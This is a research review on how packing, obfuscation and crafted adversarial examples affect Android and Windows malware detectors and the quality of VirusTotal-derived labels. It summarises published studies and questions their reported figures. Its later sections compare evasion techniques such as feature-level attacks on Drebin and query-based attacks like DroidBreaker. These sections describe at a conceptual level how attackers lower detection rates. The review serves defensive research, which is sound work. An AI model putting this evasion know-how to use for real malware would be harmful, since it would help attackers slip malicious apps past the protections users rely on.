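
### Do the engines run the apps?

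An engine that ran a packed app for long enough could observe the restored code. To test whether engines do this, Meng and colleagues built apps that contained no malware but downloaded a known malicious sample at launch. They used 2,000 different samples and checked the verdicts for seven days. Only one engine flagged the apps.

The download server still received requests from 49 separate groups of computers, so somebody was examining the apps. Some systems may have run them without passing the result to the engine on VirusTotal. Others may have found the download address in the file and visited it without running the app. A sandbox with no internet connection could not have contacted the server, so the experiment cannot rule out further dynamic analysis. But the results suggest that VirusTotal verdicts on new apps depend mostly on static evidence, which a packer is designed to remove.

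### Consequences for labels

Because engines respond in opposite ways, packed malware and packed benign apps can get similar detection counts. The five engines that often started flagging apps did so at rates of 100%, 99.9%, 96.7%, 77.3% and 73.2%. If these rates also hold for benign apps, packing one with this packer would add about 4.5 detections on average, compared with about 1.3 for re-signing alone. Four detections are enough for a malware label under the rule Haque and colleagues used. *MH-1M* warns that one or two detections may be a false positive, and treats eight or more as much stronger evidence of malware.

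Packed malware would gain detections from the same engines but lose them from at least ten others. A sample that 30 engines flagged before packing could end up with not many more detections than a packed game. With this packer, a count of four or five would reveal little about whether the hidden code is malicious. These estimates apply to one packer, and engines may respond differently to others.

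## Do detectors mistake obfuscation for malice?

A classifier learns whatever separates the malicious apps in its training data from the benign ones, which need not be malicious behaviour. If packers are more common among the malicious apps, then the loader's code, its native library and its calls to decryption functions all help predict the label. Machine-learning researchers call such a feature a shortcut. It works on new apps that resemble the training data but fails on a legitimate banking app that uses the same packer.

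### How much a packer reveals

Let p_m be the share of malicious apps with a packer and p_b the share of benign apps with one. In a collection with equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, the probability that a packed app is malicious is

p_m / (p_m + p_b).

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, and 10% of the malware is packed, roughly the rate Blazquez and Tapiador found. If the benign apps come from Google Play, where 0.59% were packed, the probability that a packed app is malicious is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.0059), or about 94%. If they come from Huawei's AppGallery, where 43% were packed, it is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.43), or about 19%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a store in which one app in ten is malicious.

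| Source of the benign apps | Benign apps with a packer | Packed app is malicious, equal numbers | Packed app is malicious, one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 0.59% | 94% | 65% |
| Huawei AppGallery | 43% | 19% | 2.5% |

These numbers only illustrate how strongly the answer depends on the market, because the malware came from neither store. Still, a model trained on this malware and Google Play apps will tend to treat the packer's traces as a sign of malware, whereas one trained on the same malware and AppGallery apps could treat them as a sign that an app is harmless.

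An ordinary test would barely reveal that a detector treats packing as a sign of malice. About six in 1,000 benign Google Play apps are packed, so flagging them all would add only 0.6 percentage points to the detector's false positive rate. On AppGallery, the same detector would flag at least 43% of benign apps.

A detector that flags every packed app would catch all the malware in a test that contains only packed malware. Only packed or obfuscated benign apps can expose this problem, and many studies have not used them. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers on learned static detection of Windows malware. Ten did not mention packing or obfuscation, and ten worked only with unpacked programs. Seven claimed good results on both packed and unpacked programs, but did not discuss whether malicious and benign programs were packed equally often.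 The other three concentrated on packed programs, but used only a few packers for the benign ones.

### Controlled experiments on Windows programs

The closest thing to a direct test is a Windows study in which Aghakhani and colleagues controlled which programs were packed and with which packers. The way a detector learns to treat packing as a sign of malice should carry over to Android, but the error rates do not, because Windows programs have no equivalent of the Android manifest with its list of permissions.

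They assembled 50,724 programs encountered in practice: 4,396 unpacked benign ones, 12,647 packed benign ones and 33,681 packed malicious ones. They then ran them all through nine commercial or free packers to create a second, laboratory collection. Their main classifier was a random forest with 56,543 static features, including file headers, imported functions, strings and short byte sequences.

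In the first experiment, a classifier trained on unpacked benign programs and packed malware wrongly flagged 2.6% of new unpacked benign programs and 23.4% of packed benign programs. When the training set contained malware packed with the laboratory packers and no packed benign programs, the classifier wrongly flagged 99.8% of packed benign programs.

The classifier could also learn to label programs by their packer. Aghakhani and colleagues packed the benign training programs with four of the nine packers and the malicious ones with the other five, then swapped the two groups of packers for the test. Accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.6%, depending on how they divided the packers, because the classifier had learned to identify the packer and almost nothing about the program inside it.

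Next, they gradually raised the packed share of the benign training programs from zero to 100%, while all the malware remained packed. In the laboratory collection, the false positive rate on packed programs fell from 99.8% to 16.0%, so the classifier was using something besides packing. But in the collection of real-world programs, the false positive rate on unpacked programs rose from 3.2% to 16.2% as the training set included fewer of them.

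The features the classifier had found were often incidental. Many packers leave the headers of a program's embedded files intact, including those of CAB archives, a Windows compression format. In the original collection, 6,717 benign programs contained CAB headers, compared with only 1,269 malicious ones. These headers therefore helped the classifier recognise benign programs, although they have nothing to do with whether a program is harmful.

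This explains much of the classifier's results on unfamiliar packers. Aghakhani and colleagues left one packer out of training at a time, then tested the classifier on programs packed with it.

| Packer left out of training | Malicious programs flagged | Benign programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Petite | 95.5% | 5.2% |
| MPRESS | 95.5% | 5.4% |
| Themida | 96.7% | 6.2% |
| PELock | 96.3% | 7.3% |
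| UPX | 95.7% | 11.2% |
| Obsidium | 96.7% | 17.4% |
| tElock | 98.0% | 43.7% |
| PECompact | 97.9% | 47.5% |
| kkrunchy | 97.5% | 83.1% |

The detection rate barely changes from row to row, so a test on malware alone would have made the classifier look equally robust to all nine packers. But the false positive rate varies from 5% to 83%. The classifier had relied on version information as a sign that a program was benign. kkrunchy strips this information out, while the other packers usually keep it, so the classifier flagged nearly everything packed with kkrunchy.

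Unfamiliar packers do not always cause false alarms, though. When the team trained the classifier on the laboratory packers and tested it on real-world packed programs, it flagged only 7.3% of the benign ones but missed 41.8% of the malware. The packers that malware authors write themselves may leave very different traces from those of the nine products.

Most programs in the laboratory collection were packed twice, because about three quarters of the benign originals and all the malicious ones were already packed. Double packing is probably unusual among honest developers, so the exact error rates may not apply to ordinary protected software.

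In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues used a single packer but compared learned models with antivirus products. They trained two models on about two million Windows programs. One counts short byte sequences, and the other, MalConv, is a neural network that processes a file's raw bytes. The team then scanned about 80,000 other programs, half of them malicious, before and after packing both classes with UPX, a common compression tool.

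| Detector | Malware flagged, original | Malware flagged, packed | Benign flagged, original | Benign flagged, packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte sequences | 98.7% | 95.0% | 7.9% | 25.2% |
| MalConv | 97.2% | 92.2% | 9.3% | 31.9% |
| Antivirus 1 | 99.5% | 60.8% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Antivirus 2 | 64.9% | 56.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Antivirus 3 | 80.5% | 57.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Antivirus 4 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 6.2% | 6.6% |

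The learned models kept detecting most of the malware but flagged three times as many benign programs. Three of the four antivirus products missed more malware, while their false positive rates rose only slightly or fell. The fourth product probably unpacks UPX files before scanning them. Fleshman and colleagues write that packing increased the products' false positives, but their own figures contradict this.

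Fleshman and colleagues attribute the learned models' false alarms to their training data, in which most of the packed programs were malicious. The models still correctly classified at least 68% of the packed benign programs, so they had not simply learned to treat all packed programs as malicious. UPX leaves some of the file readable, which was evidently enough for the models to recognize most of these programs as benign.

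Detectors can mistake obfuscation for malice even when no packer is involved. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of Obfuscation* (2023) reports that an uneven share of obfuscated code in the training set led detectors of malicious JavaScript to recognise obfuscation instead of malicious behaviour.

### Obfuscated benign apps on Android

Nobody seems to have published the same experiment for Android packers. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that their findings may apply to Android, and Molina-Coronado and colleagues call for studies to check this. The best available evidence comes from tests on benign apps that were obfuscated but not packed.

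One of these is the 2022 comparison by Molina-Coronado and colleagues. The table gives its false positive rates.

| Detector | Original | Renaming | Code changes | Encryption | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroDialysis | 29.1% | 28.8% | 7.2% | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| BasicBlocks | 9.7% | 16.3% | 63.1% | 13.7% | 9.5% |
| Drebin | 4.3% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 13.8% | 13.6% |
| DroidDet | 8.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
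| DroidDetector | 33.5% | 21.6% | 10.2% | 12.6% | 21.1% |
| HMMDetector | 56.0% | 48.9% | 78.6% | 68.4% | 77.9% |
| ICCDetector | 9.3% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| MaMaDroid | 8.5% | 3.4% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 4.8% |

Obfuscation does not generally make a benign Android app look malicious. The false positive rate fell in 24 of the 32 comparisons with the original apps, and it fell under every treatment for DroidDet, ICCDetector and MaMaDroid. The new detector in *Light up that Droid!* also flagged fewer benign apps after obfuscation than before.

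The decreases in false alarms are less certain than the increases, because the training and test apps probably overlapped, which would have made false alarms rarer. False alarms increased for Drebin, BasicBlocks and HMMDetector despite this.

Only some of these increases suggest a shortcut in which the detector treats obfuscation as evidence of malice. Such a detector should flag more malware and more benign apps once they are obfuscated, as HMMDetector did after code changes. Under encryption, Drebin caught less malware but raised more false alarms, so it seems to have lost evidence about both classes. After code changes, BasicBlocks flagged 63% of the benign apps but only 21% of the malware. This is worse than guessing, and a rule that obfuscated apps are malicious cannot explain it.

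The experiment was also unlikely to reveal a shortcut. The training apps dated from 2012 to 2015, before ObfuscAPK existed, so the detectors could not have learned to associate that tool's particular traces with malware. They could learn to make that association with a commercial packer that appears in thousands of malicious training apps. The false alarms of Ruggia and colleagues' native-code classifier are closer to this situation, since nearly all were benign apps that their developers had protected.

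Tests without obfuscated benign apps cannot show whether a detector mistakes obfuscation for malice. Bacci and co-workers restored much of a static Android malware detector's performance by adding obfuscated malware, but no obfuscated benign apps, to its training data. Aghakhani and colleagues object that the detector may therefore have learned to recognise obfuscation instead of malware.

*DaDiDroid* (2019) avoids part of this problem. Its detector takes its features from a graph of an app's API calls, and the paper reports 91% accuracy after training only on obfuscated apps. If every training app is obfuscated, the detector cannot learn to separate the classes by the presence of obfuscation, but it could still use differences in the tools applied to each class. Accuracy also does not distinguish missed malware from false alarms. The whole collection had about two benign apps for every malicious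 one. If the test set had the same mix and all the errors were false alarms, the false positive rate would have been about 13%.

### How labels pass the error on

The benign apps in the examples so far were labeled correctly. In practice, labels usually come from the antivirus engines on VirusTotal, and some of these engines also flag apps for being obfuscated. If enough engines flag a benign protected game, it enters the training set as malware, and the detector learns from it to associate protection with malware.

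Aghakhani and colleagues tested six engines that their vendors or VirusTotal described as learned detectors using only static features. For each packer, they submitted 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious Windows programs in February 2019. The engines flagged 67% to 92% of the packed benign programs and 66% to 91% of the packed malicious ones, and the two rates were within two percentage points of each other for every combination of engine and packer. The engines' verdicts were therefore almost useless for telling malicious programs from benign ones in this collection.

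Counting how many engines flagged a file would not have helped much. The team also used Themida, a commercial packer, to pack 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10. Of these, 564 (92%) were each flagged by more than ten engines, so most of the thresholds researchers use would label all 564 as malware.

Android has a similar problem. *Uncovering and Mitigating the Impact of Code Obfuscation on Dataset Annotation* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies it using 12,538 apps from CICMalDroid, whose labels do not depend only on VirusTotal. The researchers applied each of 11 ObfuscAPK techniques separately and obtained 131,894 scan reports. Benign apps gained detections after obfuscation and most malicious apps lost them, so the two groups became harder to tell apart by detection count.

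With a threshold of one engine, more than 95% of the obfuscated benign apps would have counted as malware. Obfuscation is probably not the only cause, because ObfuscAPK also rebuilds and re-signs an app, and Meng and colleagues found that a different certificate alone can trigger some engines. Two of the engines in Gao and colleagues' test flagged many more benign apps after every technique, even one that only reordered manifest entries, and at a threshold of one, either engine could change a label by itself.

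String encryption had a much larger effect. More than half of the benign apps with encrypted strings gained over 15 detections. Re-signing can hardly explain such a large increase, and these apps would still be labelled as malware even if the threshold were raised to ten engines.

Discarding doubtful apps can strengthen the association between packing and malware in the training data. Haque and colleagues label an app benign only if no engine flags it, and they discard apps with one to three detections. Suppose 43% of a store's benign apps are packed, but only a tenth of these (an invented figure) have no detections, while all the unpacked ones have none. The packed share of the remaining benign apps is then 0.043 / (0.043 + 0.57), or 7%. With 10% of the malware packed and equal numbers in each class, the probability that a packed training app is malicious rises from 19% to 59%, even if no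 packed benign app is mislabelled as malware.

Testing with the same labels can hide the error. If the engines led researchers to label 60 of 100 harmless packed apps as malware, discard 35 and label 5 as benign, a detector that flagged all 100 would appear to make 60 correct detections and only 5 false alarms. A detector that correctly passed all 100 would appear to miss 60 malicious apps.

To measure how much damage such labels do, Gao and colleagues trained Drebin and MalScan on a balanced set of benign and malicious apps, then replaced part of the training set with obfuscated versions and relabelled those as malicious if at least one engine flagged them. They left the test apps unchanged. The table gives the F-scores.

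| Obfuscated share of the training set | Drebin, call indirection | Drebin, string encryption | MalScan, call indirection | MalScan, string encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| 10% | 0.968 | 0.959 | 0.970 | 0.961 |
| 30% | 0.934 | 0.888 | 0.956 | 0.910 |
| 50% | 0.840 | 0.724 | 0.918 | 0.792 |

Both detectors tolerated obfuscation in 10% of the training apps, but encrypting strings in half of them lowered Drebin's F-score by 26%. (The paper reports 35.6% because it divides the drop by the lower score.) The detectors became worse at classifying apps that nobody had obfuscated for the test.

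Obfuscation changed both the features and the labels in the training set, but the labels account for much of the loss. When Gao and colleagues labeled the half-obfuscated training set using a selected group of engines, Drebin's performance improved by 15% and MalScan's by 19%. The experiment is still severe because a threshold of one mislabels nearly every obfuscated benign app. With half the training set replaced, almost half of the benign training apps were mislabeled. Many published datasets use higher thresholds, which would reduce wrong labels from engines that flag apps only because they were rebuilt.

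Label errors caused by obfuscation may be particularly harmful because they follow a pattern. If a thousand mislabelled apps all contain the same loader, the model learns to associate that loader with the wrong label, whereas the effects of unrelated errors partly cancel out. Haque and colleagues cite evidence that errors which depend on an app's features do more damage than evenly spread ones, and that even a small number can reduce accuracy substantially.

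Aghakhani and colleagues warn of an endless loop in which researchers train detectors on polluted labels and then use those detectors to label new data. Their experiments support the first step, but whether the second happens depends on how vendors train their engines, which vendors seldom disclose.

### Figures on label noise in malware families

*When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) states in its introduction that over 60% of malware samples are obfuscated, and that this makes the family labels of 60% to 75% of malware incorrect. Researchers usually derive a sample's family from the names that several antivirus engines give it.

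The first figure goes back to the 63.5% from Dong and colleagues, which covers only identifier renaming.

For the second, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study and the 2024 VirusTotal experiment by Gao and colleagues. That experiment compared samples before and after deliberate obfuscation, so its percentages describe obfuscated samples, not malware in general. Zhang and colleagues use this narrower meaning later in their paper, where they write that 65% to 75% of the obfuscated samples introduce label noise. If 63.5% of malware were obfuscated and 60% to 75% of those samples had wrong labels, the share for all malware would be 38% to 48%. Even this estimate is doubtful, because it assumes that renaming in the wild disturbs labels as much as the laboratory techniques did.

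The figures also concern errors in family names, rather than confusion between malicious and benign apps. A banking trojan given another family's name is still labelled as malware, so a detector that only separates malicious from benign apps would train on it correctly. A changed label may also be right, since the original name may have been wrong.

Obfuscation makes it much harder to classify malware families. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network on 11,455 samples from 74 families. With Drebin's features, the average F-score, with families weighted equally, fell from 0.610 without added obfuscation to 0.428 when 70% of the samples were obfuscated. Both wrong labels and changed features contribute to this loss.

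### When protection is real evidence

A detector should not ignore protection altogether. In a store where one app in ten is malicious and benign apps are packed as rarely as in Google Play, a packed app has a 65% chance of being malicious, compared with 10% for a randomly chosen app. A detector that ignored this information would make more errors overall.

But a packer is useful only as one piece of evidence among several. A detector that relied on it alone would miss 90% of the malware in this store, and more than a third of its alarms would be false. With a moderate weight, the presence of a packer can be enough to flag an app that also requests suspicious permissions, while a packed game with an ordinary manifest still passes. If the weight is so large that a packer alone determines the verdict, the false alarms fall mainly on developers with good reason to protect their apps, such as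 banks.

Which packer a program uses can be better evidence of malice than whether it is packed, as with custom packers that only criminals use. Aghakhani and colleagues found traces of 13 packers only in malicious programs. They also cite a study of three million Windows downloads in 2014, in which 58% of the malicious files and 54% of the benign ones used known packers. Packing alone was almost no evidence of malice in that sample, and more than half of the 69 packers appeared in both classes.

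Trusting a packer because most of its users are honest developers is riskier. In the experiment with separate groups of packers, the classifier labelled malware as benign when it was packed with a packer from the benign group. A commercial packer's customers can change much faster than a detector's training data, and a single criminal with a licence could exploit that trust.

To test the hardest case, in which packing leaves a classifier nothing else to examine, Aghakhani and colleagues wrote a simple packer that encrypts the whole program. A classifier trained and tested on its output was still 72.7% accurate, because the benign programs in the collection tended to be larger and encryption does not hide size. Accuracy fell to 56.9% without file size and a related measure of randomness, and to 50%, no better than chance, after the team repeated feature selection on the remaining features.

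A classifier could then either flag or pass every program from such a packer, so their conclusion that it must call them all malicious goes too far. Which policy causes fewer errors depends on what share of the packer's users are criminals, and a false alarm may do more or less harm than a missed infection. If the two errors are equally harmful, flagging every packed app would be better than passing them all in the Google Play example, where 65% of them are malicious, but much worse in AppGallery, where 97.5% are harmless.

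## Does ordinary obfuscation evade detectors better than crafted adversarial examples?

Crafted adversarial examples have usually reduced detection much more than ordinary obfuscation when the attacker knows or can query the detector. However, many published adversarial attacks break the malware, and obfuscation requires no knowledge of the detector. It is still unclear whether full packing does better than a crafted attack, because no published test seems to compare the two under the same conditions.

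### Why attackers may prefer obfuscation

An attacker can obfuscate an app without knowing anything about the detector. They don't need to find out which features it uses, submit test apps or compute gradients, which measure how much the detector's score changes with a small change in each feature. Ready-made obfuscation tools are available, and obfuscated code also takes human analysts longer to understand.

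Obfuscation can also affect many detectors at once. In a hypothetical example, ten detectors each catch 90% of a malware family. An obfuscator lowers all ten rates to 70%, while an attack crafted against one detector lowers that detector's rate to 5% and leaves the other nine unchanged. On average, 7 detectors would flag an obfuscated sample and about 8.2 would flag a crafted one. The crafted attack would do better if it also worked on detectors with similar features.

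Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that criminals use much simpler methods than most research on adversarial examples assumes. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also examined pages scanned by a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, so experts had to check them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, the team found decades-old tricks.

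Their argument also concerns effort. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could query but not inspect. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their own expertise. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of how much work an attack takes. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

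Other papers have reached similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks often cited as real-world cases and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats the observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

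This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A successful attack may never reach an incident database, and the victim may not know how the attacker designed it. The phishing study looked only at pages that left the detector unsure, so it would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove their answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

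*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could also craft adversarial examples without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best ones. Packers found in Android malware show that its authors use ordinary protection tools, but they may do so mainly to slow down analysts or evade signatures. The popularity of packers is therefore not evidence that they work better than adversarial examples against learned detectors.

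### DexGuard and feature-level attacks on Drebin

Ordinary obfuscation does not target the features that decide a detector's verdict, so it may leave them intact or even make an app look more malicious. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) warn in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that mass obfuscation may arouse suspicion, because antivirus companies often label apps malicious simply for being obfuscated or packed.

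An early study by Demontis and colleagues (2017) tested both obfuscation and crafted adversarial examples on one detector, Drebin. They trained it on 30,000 apps, repeated the experiment with ten random splits, and set the threshold to flag 1% of benign apps. For the obfuscation test, they applied four DexGuard techniques and three combinations of them to about 1,500 malware samples, which gave about 10,500 obfuscated samples. For the crafted attacks, they changed the feature values that would lower the detector's score most.

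They also tested a hardened version of Drebin called Sec-SVM. If an attacker changes K features, each from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, the score of a linear detector can fall by at most

|w₍₁₎| + |w₍₂₎| + … + |w₍K₎| ≤ K · max |w|,

where w₍₁₎, w₍₂₎ and so on are the weights in descending order of size, ignoring their signs. A detector with a few very large weights is therefore easy to evade. Sec-SVM minimises the same training objective as Drebin, but keeps every weight between a fixed lower and upper limit. This forces it to spread its decision over more features.

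The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in Drebin and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. If both models gave an app a score of 2, one change could be enough to evade Drebin, since 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. Evading Sec-SVM would take at least five changes, because four could lower its score only to 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0, which still counts as malware.

An attacker with complete knowledge needed two changes to reduce Drebin's detection rate to 60% and fifteen to reduce Sec-SVM's to the same level. (Demontis and colleagues describe this as roughly a tenfold improvement, but the increase from two to fifteen is 7.5-fold.) Attacks that used only the feature set and similar sample data were less effective. By contrast, none of the DexGuard treatments reduced either detector's detection rate below 90%.

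Of the DexGuard techniques, encrypting whole classes hurt detection the most because it hid many API calls. A detector that relies on system API calls and the manifest can withstand an obfuscator that leaves both mostly readable, as DexGuard did. It may not withstand one that hides the calls, as VOLTRON's results under reflection show.

The choice of features also limits what hardening can achieve. After many crafted changes, the malware's feature values nearly matched those of benign apps. Demontis and colleagues conclude that no learning method could then separate the two classes well, however it assigned its weights.

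The comparison has two important weaknesses. First, DexGuard produced actual APKs, whereas the crafted attacks changed only feature values and nobody built the corresponding apps. The 60% figure therefore shows how fragile Drebin's decision rule was, but not how often working malware would have evaded it. Second, the two tests seem to have used malware from different collections.

### How many crafted apps still work?

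Later researchers did build altered apps, and reported even larger drops in detection. In *Android HIV*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) reduced Drebin's detection rate from 97% to 1% and MaMaDroid's from 96% to 1%. In every scenario they considered, the attacker knew which features the detector used. Obfuscation had a much smaller effect in the 2022 comparison by Molina-Coronado and colleagues, where Drebin still detected at least 74% of the malware in every obfuscation test and MaMaDroid at least 53%. The two studies used different samples and detector versions, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

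In *When the Guard failed the Droid*, Berger, Hajaj and Dvir (2020) cut the detection rate of some detectors to 0%. They exploited a weakness in a feature-extraction library that many detectors share, so a crafted attack does not always depend on details of one model. But some of their altered apps no longer worked. Such an app can evade a detector without threatening users, so they argue that a test should check whether altered malware still works and is still malicious, as well as whether it evades detection.

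In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) checked this more thoroughly than earlier researchers had. They ran original and altered apps on a real phone, simulated the same user actions on both, and compared the security-related API calls the apps made. The table gives results for their attack, also called DroidBreaker, and three earlier ones. The first column covers apps that the attack could build and the phone could install, and the other two cover a smaller sample of these.

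| Attack | Built and installed | No fatal errors in the logs | Same monitored API calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and co-workers, after repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Adversarial Deep Ensemble | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

Before the repairs, the published code for the attack by Pierazzi and co-workers built only four apps out of 100 against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM, and none of the four ran properly. (For the repaired version, the text of *DroidBreaker* gives 38 working apps, not 32.) Adversarial Deep Ensemble could not build any of the test apps, so Scano and colleagues tested samples its designers had released.

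Earlier success rates are probably too high because they count apps that no longer work. AdvDroidZero evaded Drebin for 84% of the malware with up to 40 queries. Scano and colleagues multiply this by the share of apps that still worked, which gives 48%. The same calculation lowers DroidBreaker's rate from 94% to 86%. It assumes that apps that evade detection are as likely to work as detected ones. If the most heavily altered apps are both more likely to evade detection and more likely to break, the corrected rates are still too high.

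Ordinary obfuscators also break apps. Only 61% of the obfuscated apps that Hammad and colleagues checked ran like the originals, so a fair comparison would correct for broken apps in both ordinary obfuscation and crafted attacks.

DroidBreaker also shows that the weakness Demontis and colleagues found can be exploited in practice. With full knowledge of the detector, it always evaded both Drebin and Sec-SVM, though Sec-SVM required more changes, an average of 6.2 features compared with 1.0 for Drebin. When the attacker could only submit apps and see their scores, DroidBreaker still evaded four detectors 94% to 100% of the time after ten queries, on malware from 2018.

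Recent defences have similar problems, at least in theory. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, gave the attacker full knowledge of several defended detectors. Four of these had a second model to recognise adversarial examples, but over 90% of attacks on them succeeded with fewer than ten changed features. The most robust defence, PAD-SMA, limited this to 36%, but the rate rose to 95% with no limit on the number of changes. The attacks altered feature values rather than apps, so these are worst-case results for the models and do not show that each attack would produce working malware.

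### Direct comparisons

Few researchers have tested ordinary obfuscation and crafted adversarial examples on the same detectors. Molina-Coronado and colleagues left adversarial attacks out of their 2022 comparison to keep it manageable. The closest recent test for Android is the 2025 study by Doan and colleagues, who built obfuscated and adversarial versions of apps from the same test set. The adversarial versions differed from the originals only in their permissions and intents. The table gives detection rates for each of DMLDroid's three parts on its own.

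| Input | Original | Renaming, code changes and encryption together | Crafted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and intents | 97.9% | 97.7% | 4.7% |
| Image of the DEX file | 97.2% | 98.2% | Little change |
| Sequence of API calls | 92.5% | 95.0% | Little change |

As the first row shows, obfuscation hardly affected the model that uses permissions and intents, whereas the crafted attack made it miss nearly all the malware. The attacker knew the type of features the model used and could see its verdicts, but did not know its algorithm or weights. The attack had little effect on the other two models because it did not alter the features they use.

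Adding an unaffected input did not always help. The version of DMLDroid that combined permissions and intents with the DEX image had the highest F-score on the original apps, 0.990, but it fell to 0.019 under attack. The version with all three inputs scored 0.993 under attack, because it could give more weight to the two unaffected ones. However, the attack targeted only the permissions model. An attacker who queried the complete system might have found changes that affected it too.

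Doan and colleagues used a less demanding test than *DroidBreaker* did to check that the adversarial apps still worked, so the true share may be lower than the 95% they report. But even if half the adversarial apps were broken, the attack would have been far more effective against the permissions model than obfuscation was.

A second comparison seems to favour crafted attacks but is much harder to interpret. *BinCtx* (2025) presents a detector that combines an image of the bytecode with information about an app's context and libraries. Its F-score was 90% on 400 open-source apps, 84% after a commercial tool had hardened them, and 77% on a separate set of adversarial samples. The two tests used different apps, which alone may explain the gap between 84% and 77%. More than 80% of the apps in the main dataset were already obfuscated, which may also have prepared the detector for the hardened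 apps.

The adversarial samples in *BinCtx* came from the work behind Adversarial Deep Ensemble. Scano and colleagues tested 50 samples from that source, and only 8 still behaved like the originals. If the samples in *BinCtx* were similar, most of the malware in its adversarial test may not have worked.

*Evading Deep Learning-Based Malware Detectors via Obfuscation* (2024) reports that, on Windows, obfuscation generally evaded detection better than reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a detector's responses which changes help. Reinforcement learning did better only on spyware. Combining the two was more effective than either alone, and including obfuscation raised evasion rates by an average of 17.8%. The target seems to have been MalConv, which takes raw bytes as input. Obfuscation rewrites many of those bytes, so the result may not apply to an Android detector that uses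 permissions and system API calls.

The two categories also overlap in the combined attack. DroidBreaker's changes include renaming, string encryption and reflection, which ordinary obfuscators also offer. It is a crafted attack because it selects changes by their effect on the detector. Better results for such an attack are therefore evidence that targeting helps, not that obfuscation techniques are ineffective.

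### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would make an obfuscated and a crafted version of each working malware sample and run both through the same detector, with the threshold fixed in advance. A third version, rebuilt and re-signed but otherwise unchanged, would serve as a control. A version with random changes would also help, by showing whether it matters which features are changed. Liu and colleagues included random changes alongside a gradient-based attack.

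The test should use the same samples for both methods and count an evasion as successful only if the altered app still does what the original did. Scano and colleagues attacked only malware that the detector had caught in its original form, while obfuscation studies often include malware that the detector already missed. If a detector catches 80% of all malware and an attack succeeds on 94% of the caught samples, overall detection falls from 80% to about 5%.

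Results should also report how much knowledge of the detector, how many queries and how many hours of skilled work an attack needs. Even a few queries may be hard to make, because a real system can limit them or delay its answers. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a spam filter at Facebook that delays its verdicts and whose first layers are designed to block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries.

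The table shows how far three of the studies meet these requirements.

| Requirement | Demontis and colleagues | Doan and colleagues | Scano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests both approaches | Yes | Yes | Crafted attacks only |
| Same malware for both | Apparently not | Yes | Does not apply |
| Same detector for both | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
| Stated false positive rate | 1% | No | No |
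| Checks that apps still work | No | Crafted versions only | Yes |
| States the attacker's knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits the number of queries | Does not apply | No | Yes |
| Measures human effort | No | No | No |

None of these studies meets all the requirements, but there is still fairly strong evidence that a well-informed crafted attack reduces detection more than lighter obfuscation does. In Doan and colleagues' test, the difference for the permissions model was 93 percentage points, which is too large for the weaker functionality check to explain. There is much less evidence about attackers who cannot query the detector or learn its features, and an ordinary obfuscator may be the better option for them.

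Commercial engines are closer to what an attacker faces, but the results for them are less clear. Scano and colleagues submitted 100 malicious apps to VirusTotal, where an average of 27% of engines flagged the originals, 22% flagged re-signed copies and 13% flagged versions altered by DroidBreaker. The attack could use up to ten queries per app to reduce detections. Some of the drop from 22% to 13% may come from rebuilding the apps, because the control copies were only re-signed. The test also didn't include ordinarily obfuscated copies of the same apps, so it is unclear whether the targeted changes did better than an obfuscator would have.

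### Packing needs a separate test

The comparisons above provide almost no evidence about full packing. Demontis and colleagues excluded it because packers can defeat static analysis entirely, and because the traces they leave may justify switching to dynamic analysis. Scano and colleagues removed packed apps to avoid unrelated crashes. They add that most attacks of this kind require taking an app apart and rebuilding it, which often fails for packed apps.

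Against a detector that uses only DEX code, packing could reduce detection as much as a crafted attack. But the classification then depends on the weight the detector has learned for the loader, and a high weight would expose the packed malware. A crafted attack can avoid such features if the attacker knows about them or can see how the score changes.

Packing should therefore work best in stores where many honest developers use the same packer, whereas a crafted attack depends less on what other developers do. A fair test of packing would have to include packed benign apps and report both the share of malware that evades detection and the false alarms in each store.

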